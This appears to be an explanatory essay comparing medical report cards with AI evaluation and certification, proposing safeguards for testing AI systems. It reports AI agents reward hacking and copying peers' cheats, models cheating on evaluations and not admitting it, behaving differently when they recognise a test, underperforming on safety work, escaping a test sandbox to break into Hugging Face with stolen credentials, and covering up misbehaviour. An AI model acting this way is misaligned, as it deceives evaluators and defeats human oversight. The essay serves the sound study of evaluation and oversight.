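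How often an agent cheats depends on its instructions and on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests was acceptable, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

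The 33 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because the instructions made passing the tests the only thing that mattered. But a developer who trains and instructs a system to pass a certification test could create similar conditions. Peer influence also occurs in medicine, where more than half of the cardiologists who answered the New York and Massachusetts survey said colleagues had pressed them to avoid angioplasties because the patient might die.

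When a test measures ability, cheating can make a system look more capable than it is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked in its own tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit to it when asked, so evaluators have to examine what a system did. AISI reads through the records of its published ability tests to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the results.

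The nearest medical counterpart to an AI system cheating on a test is a hospital leaving a death out of the registry. A surgeon or hospital that hides a death benefits from the better score and can lose a license for it, but an AI system has no license of its own, so its developer has to answer for cheating the developer may not have wanted. AI cheating is easier to investigate in one respect, because investigators can record every step the system took and run the same task a hundred more times, whereas a medical chart seldom shows whether a wrong entry was deliberate.

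### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that its testers might want to see whether it was paying attention. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a later case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet read transcripts of tests for misbehavior and often worked out the tests' precise purpose.

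In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's main results as an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Resnic and colleagues used the same measure of accuracy for Massachusetts's angioplasty model.

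Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They ask a model up to five questions about each transcript and count every answer that points to a test as 1 and every other answer as 0. The average is the transcript's score:

P(test) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. These figures don't show how much models have improved since Needham and colleagues' study, because the transcripts and questions have changed. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, which can lower a model's measured AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model judged the real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so a different mixture of transcripts can change the ranking.

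*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), this separation improves with model size, following a power law. Such a classifier may pick up any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their length or tidiness, so its success doesn't prove that a model uses the distinction when it acts.

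### How awareness could change a score

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, or act on that recognition. Some evidence suggests that models do consider it. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Anthropic found that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The true rates of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in writing.

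Several experiments also suggest that models' awareness of being tested can affect their behavior. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the models' behavior on safety tests shifted. Because the researchers manipulated the models directly, these experiments don't establish how much an ordinary test misleads evaluators. Awareness might make a model behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it treats the consequences in a simulation as unreal.

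The possible error is large even if models are only fairly good at recognizing tests. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognizes 80 percent of tests but also mistakes 20 percent of real cases for tests. Evaluators will then see misbehavior in 0.20 × 10, or 2 percent, of test cases, while users will see it in 0.80 × 10, or 8 percent, of real ones. For a system that behaves this way,

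rate in the test / rate in use = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

where s is the share of tests it recognizes and f is the share of real cases it mistakes for tests. In this example the test reveals a quarter of the true rate. If s rises to 95 percent and f falls to 5 percent, it reveals only one-nineteenth. If the system can't tell the difference at all, s equals f and the test gives the right answer, even though the system still behaves better whenever it suspects a test.

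Doctors in New York could tell much more easily which cases would count, because the state's rules specified them. For example, the state stopped counting shock patients. But report cards cover nearly all of a surgeon's bypass patients, so a surgeon who took care only when the result counted would still take care with almost everyone. An AI system may face a few thousand test cases before its release and millions of real ones afterward. If it behaved well only in the test, its users would get almost no benefit.

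### Results that understate ability

A test can also make a system look less capable than it is. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had completed about 10 percent of the graded work when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when similar work was presented as research to make AI more capable. If the tasks were equally hard, the model could have done more of the safety work than it did. The results varied with how the work was described, so they aren't evidence that the model had recognized a test. But they do mean evaluators can't treat a low result as proof of low ability.

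This matters most when the developer needs a low score. Suppose a regulator allows the release of any model that completes less than 12 percent of the tasks in a test of some dangerous skill. A model that could complete 16 percent but completes only 10 percent will pass. A larger test won't correct the error, because it only measures more precisely what the model did. Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error from about 6 points either way to about 0.6, but the model still scores 10 percent.

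Cheating and underperformance won't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different tests. A model could exploit a loophole in a software-writing test and seem more capable than it is, but underperform on a hacking test and seem less dangerous than it is.

Report cards for surgeons never had this problem, because surgeons have no reason to hide their skill. No state gives a hospital permission to operate because its patients did badly. Statisticians have spent decades separating surgeons' skill from luck and case mix, but they have not needed a method to find out how well a surgeon could operate if the surgeon tried harder.

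## Which safeguards from medicine would work for AI

Medical regulators have tried many ways to keep report cards from doing harm, and most could be adapted for AI. Evaluators can test every AI system on the same cases and repeat the tests, so some safeguards would work better than they do in medicine. Others would work less well, because a developer can replace a system overnight and thousands of copies can make the same mistake.

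### Counting everyone who needed help

Counting deaths among all heart attack patients, treated or not, removes the incentive to turn away the sickest. This safeguard would work very well for AI tests. Every system gets the same cases, so evaluators can include the cases a system declines in its total and don't need to adjust for differences in difficulty.

Once hospitals use the system, their results again depend on case mix. A hospital that sends it only simple requests will report better results than one that sends it every request, even if both use the same version. Risk adjustment can correct for only part of this difference.

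Shahian and colleagues explain why it is easier to count everyone with a heart attack than everyone with most other conditions. A heart attack is a distinct diagnosis with few possible treatments, while for many conditions there is little good clinical data on people who had no procedure. AI products differ in a similar way. A prescription-renewal service has a natural list of the people who needed help, which is everyone who asked for a renewal, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such list because people ask it about everything from rashes to tax forms. Counting everyone who needed help therefore works much better for certifying a product in a defined use than for certifying a model.

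Someone also has to find out what happened to the patients the system didn't help. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, renews 7,200 prescriptions and passes 2,800 patients to a doctor. Seven of the patients with renewals are later hospitalized, and so are 28 of the others, some of whom ran out of medicine while they waited. The service's own record shows about 1 hospital stay per 1,000 patients, but the rate across both groups is 3.5. The developer may never hear about the 28, so the clinic or an insurer has to supply that figure.

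### Watching for refused cases

To detect risk avoidance, Shahian and colleagues suggest that other doctors review the case of every patient who was referred for treatment and then rejected. With AI, evaluators can also have the system answer the cases it refused. A random sample of 200 refused cases is enough to estimate the share of unnecessary refusals to within about 7 percentage points.

The evaluators should judge refusals by those answers as well as by whether an expert thinks the system should have tried. Shahian and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a team of specialists decides whether to operate on a high-risk patient. Members who won't be operating may recommend surgery too readily, because a death won't count against them.

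The sample must come from the version that refused the cases, so the developer has to keep old versions available. Evaluators should also compare refusal rates before and after certification for each patient group, and clinics would have to track the cases staff had stopped sending.

### Auditing records that the developer holds

New York and Massachusetts found patients and deaths missing from their registries by comparing them with lists that hospitals had not prepared for the registries. An AI system can leave a much more detailed record than a surgeon, but often only the developer has it. The developer can withhold the logs or fail to read them.

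In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to The Decoder, the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test tasks. Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the agents first misbehaved to realize that they were its own, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

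The Hugging Face analysis shows how useful records can be when someone other than the developer keeps them. A hospital could log every request it sends to an AI system and every answer it receives. Auditors could also ask for the developer's computing bills. If a developer reports 3,000 test runs but paid for about 9,000, it should explain what the rest were for.

Only people can alter a surgical chart, but an AI system may itself tamper with the evidence used to audit it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI agents were starting to cover up their misbehavior, and argued for treating the tools that observe them as critical to security. An AI audit therefore needs a copy of the log that neither the system nor its developer can change. Auditors could then use Massachusetts's method of reading every record that strongly affects the score, and also read a random sample of the rest.

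### Reviewing every exclusion

In Massachusetts, a panel of doctors decides whether a hospital can leave an angioplasty patient out of its results. AI evaluators must also decide what to leave out when a server crashes, a question turns out to be flawed or a system cheats. These decisions can determine the result. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

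Suppose a system must get 85 percent of 300 cases right to pass, and it gets 240 right, or 80 percent. The developer says 20 of the 60 failures were technical faults. If the evaluator excludes those 20 cases, the score becomes 240 out of 280, or 85.7 percent, and the system passes.

A medical panel has to decide from the chart whether a claim is justified, while an AI evaluator can repeat the disputed runs. But repeating only the failures tends to raise the score even if no technical fault caused them. The person who decides which runs to repeat should therefore see the technical log but not whether the answer was right.

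Shahian and colleagues note that such reviews are much harder to organize nationally than in one state, where local experts can meet and read the files. This is less of a problem for AI tests, since one panel can review the exclusions from a test used nationwide. Local reviewers with access to patients' records would still need to check exclusions in actual use.

They also argue that if a hospital can identify a very dangerous condition well enough to exclude it, analysts could include the condition in the risk model instead. Similarly, an AI evaluator who can identify a group of very hard cases could keep them in the test and set a separate pass mark for them.

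### Reporting hard cases separately

Massachusetts issues one angioplasty report for patients in shock or with the most severe type of heart attack, and another for everyone else. In fiscal 2014 the death rate was 5.04 percent in the first report and 0.40 percent in the second. A combined rate would reflect how many emergencies a hospital took more than how well it treated them.

The main drawback of separate reporting is that each report covers fewer patients, so chance has a larger effect. People who evaluate AI systems can avoid this by collecting more cases. If a system gets 80 percent of 1,000 hard cases right, the margin of error is only about 2.5 percentage points either way. Separate reporting should therefore work better for AI than for surgery, at least in tests.

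But too many categories can make the test unfair. Suppose a good system has a 5 percent chance of failing each of ten categories through bad luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Evaluators should choose a few categories before the test and include enough cases in each. It also makes sense to base some categories on how much harm a mistake would do, since doctors and AI systems often find different cases difficult.

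### Scoring teams, and pooling results across hospitals

An operation is a team effort, which is one reason to score hospitals instead of individual surgeons. Shahian and colleagues add that most work on improving quality happens at the hospital level. For an AI product, the equivalent of that team includes the model, the software around it and any doctor who checks its answers. Patients experience the combined result, so the product's credential should depend on their combined score.

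However, hospital scores can hide a fault in a widely used model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and 200 hospitals each use it for 500 cases. About 61 percent of the hospitals will see no dangerous answers, even though there will be about 100 across all of them. The results therefore need to be pooled by model version, which requires hospitals to report to a shared registry and state which version they used. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons already runs a national database, but it can't pool surgeons' results in this way because surgeons, unlike copies of a model, differ from one another.

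Copies of a model share its faults, so their errors are correlated. Suppose 100 doctors each have an independent 1 percent chance of missing a drug interaction. On average one doctor will miss it, and it is very unlikely that more than five will. Now suppose 100 clinics use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance that this version always misses the interaction. On average one clinic will still miss it, but either none will or all 100 will. A second copy of the same model is a poor second opinion for the same reason. A regulator should therefore limit how many patients a new version reaches at first, a restriction that would make little sense for a new surgeon.

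### Private feedback before public scores

Hospitals in northern New England improved after comparing their results confidentially. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a similar practice in computer security called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it after allowing time for a fix. Users still learn about the flaw, but without the immediate publication that could help attackers.

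METR used a version of this approach for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report before publishing the joint one. The companies could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed as evidence, but they had no editorial control.

Private feedback could work well for AI, but evaluators would have to be careful about what they tell the developer. A surgeon who learns about a mistake with one patient will probably do better with the next, but a developer who receives the exact test cases can train the model on them, which may raise the score without fixing the underlying problem. Evaluators should instead describe the type of failure, give examples from outside the test, and check the fix on new cases.

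They should also set the publication date in advance so that the developer can't postpone it indefinitely. In medicine, a delay mainly exposes patients at one hospital, but a fault in a popular model may harm people in many places while the developer works on a fix. A serious fault may require suspending the product until the fix is ready.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm

Too few records can't rule out a rare harm, even if they are all accurate. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to prescription renewals, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year would need 30 years to do that many. An AI system might complete 3,000 trials in an afternoon, which is a large advantage of testing software.

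A test that requires a perfect record can reject a very safe system. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases still has about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. The evaluator can allow a few failures if the test is longer.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to rule out more than 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
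| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% |

Before the test, the evaluator has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose a developer plans 3,000 trials, has one failure, and then continues to 4,740 trials without another. If the evaluator accepts either no failures in 3,000 trials or one in 4,740, a system that fails once in 1,000 cases has about an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

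The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator could get 3,000 trials by writing 300 cases and wording each one in ten ways, but a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others too. A common rough correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of versions of each case and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 545, and the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 180. If r is 1, they are worth only 300. Running the test on ten copies of the model doesn't help either.

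Finally, the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 2 percent of real patients have a kind of problem the test left out, and the system fails 10 percent of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least 2 in 1,000, despite 3,000 clean trials. A system that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass and still be dangerous. Supervised use provides more realistic trials, but slowly. A clinic with 50 cases a day would need 60 days to reach 3,000. If the developer makes a major change every month, the count may never reach 3,000.

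A regulator can use the same bound to decide how fast to expand a system's use. After n clean cases, the number of failures to expect in the next N cases could be as high as about

3N / n

If the system handles 3,000 cases without a failure and then goes straight to 30,000 new ones, as many as 30 failures would be unsurprising. If each new stage is only as large as all the previous ones combined, that number stays at 3 per stage. The system could go from 3,000 cases to more than a million in nine stages if it had no failures along the way. Surgeons can't expand this way, because even a surgeon with an excellent record can do only one operation at a time.

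### Secret tests and published criteria

A surgeon can know exactly how New York calculates its bypass scores without knowing who next year's patients will be. AI evaluators have to create this combination of public rules and new cases deliberately.

The argument for secret tests is that developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Some evidence comes from Kaggle, which awards medals in data science competitions for predictions scored against withheld answers. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) found that recent medals kept most of their power to predict later performance after generative AI became widely available. By contrast, research it cites found that freelancers' written proposals stopped predicting their effort once AI could write them. This evidence is about people, who may have used AI, and it shows that scoring against hidden answers can remain informative despite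 a big change in how people work.

The argument for publishing tests is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. Hall and colleagues describe how computer security experts came to reject "security by obscurity", or relying on secrecy to protect a system. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain safe even if the enemy gets hold of it. SWE-bench Verified contained bad questions for years even though it was public, and a secret test could too. A developer who failed a secret test could not contest a faulty question, and the public would have to trust the evaluator's claim that the test was hard enough.

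An evaluator could get most of the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by publishing the test's scope, scoring rules, pass mark, exclusion rules and some sample cases, but keeping the current cases secret. Cryptographers do something similar when they publish their methods and keep only the key secret. Outside experts could check the current cases in confidence, and everyone could examine them after the test is retired. Hall and colleagues want people to consider what to disclose, to whom, and with what consequences, and don't argue for disclosing every detail.

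Unlike a new key, which takes almost no effort to make, new medical cases take experts a long time to write and may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Secret questions may also stop being secret the first time anyone uses them. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which sends questions to the company's own computers. A developer could keep questions sent this way unless an agreement prevents it. An evaluator would be safer running the model on computers the developer can't monitor, or using each set of cases only once.

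### Credentials that age

Medical credentials and report cards, like AI test results, describe past work, and such evidence can lose its value quickly. Yao's study covers 444,698 entries in Kaggle competitions from 2018 to 2025. Before ChatGPT, medals less than a year old provided 99 percent of the predictive power of all medals combined, compared with 95 percent afterward.

Kaggle's lifetime tiers, such as Master and Grandmaster, count old medals as much as new ones. In 26 percent of the later entries by people with a tier, all the medals that earned the tier were more than a year old. An index that gave recent medals more weight explained later performance about 13 percent better than the tiers did. But the tiers were better for finding the best competitors. Among the top 10 percent of entrants by tier, 31.8 percent finished in the top tenth of their competition, compared with 29.5 percent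 of the top 10 percent by index.

The study also shows that old credentials can become much less predictive when a test is retired. Kaggle used to let people upload predictions, but over time it switched to running their programs on hidden data. It held 26 upload competitions with medals in 2016 and only 3 in 2024. The relationship between upload medals and later performance weakened by 82 percent. About half of that decline came from the medals getting older, because people were winning few new ones. About a quarter came from medals of the same age becoming less informative, and the cause of the rest is unclear. Kaggle continued to display the old medals at full value.

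Kaggle medals may lose value because people get rusty or change how hard they try. A stored model stays the same, so these results don't mean that an AI certificate should last a year. An AI certificate becomes outdated when the developer changes the product, or when drugs, treatment guidelines or patients change. It should therefore expire after a major change or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Changes to the software around the model must count too, since two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to the model.

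Repeating the full test after every small change to an AI system would be impractical, but evaluators can run the old and new versions on the same shorter test. They can't compare a surgeon's results from two different years this way, because the patients are different. Suppose 1,000 cases include 30 that only the old version gets right and 10 that only the new version gets right. The new version's score is 2 percentage points lower, which could easily be chance if the two versions had been tested on different sets of cases. With the same cases, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2 times in 1,000.

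When a regulator replaces a test, being able to run old versions also lets it give the new test to systems that took the old one and see how the scores correspond. Each certificate should name the test, the date and the version, and holders should have a deadline for passing the new test. Otherwise a hospital might buy a product because it passed a test that experts no longer trust.

### Whether the evaluator is independent

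All of these safeguards depend on an evaluator who can see the relevant evidence and report bad news. Massachusetts's angioplasty reviewers have conflicts of interest because they work at hospitals that the state scores, but the state requires hospitals to submit the data. AI evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see the evidence.

METR is a good example because it is fairly independent financially. Its funding comes mostly from donations, and it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. However, it uses free computing credits from AI companies and depends on those companies for access to unreleased models.

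That access comes with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. In October 2025, OpenAI asked METR to edit another report to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR did so and said its conclusions had not changed. A regulator relying on a report should know that the developer had to approve it, though one small edit is not evidence of censorship.

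On October 1, 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The dismissals raised the question of whether an evaluator can count on help from a company's employees.

According to Chan, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

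Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. It says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also deny leaking information to the press.

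Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have broken a policy while doing a job that required sharing information, especially since, according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators unless the company explains what is allowed.

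The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and on November 16 it announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But critics say the program falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

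Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

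The publication terms are better than the access terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

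Developers also have good security reasons to limit evaluators' access. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, although the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An evaluator with full access to several companies would be an attractive target. A regulator could reasonably require evaluators to work on secure computers at the company, as long as the company doesn't decide which records they can see.

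Money can still create conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's assessment is also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like private feedback than an independent audit. Such feedback can help improve a model, but it would be a weak basis for a credential.

The regulator should choose the evaluator for a credential, pay it from fees collected from all developers, and legally require that the evaluator have access to the records it needs. Employees who answer the evaluator's questions should have written rules about what they can share and legal protection when they follow those rules. A developer could then appeal a bad finding, as Massachusetts hospitals can, but couldn't replace the evaluator or narrow the next inspection.
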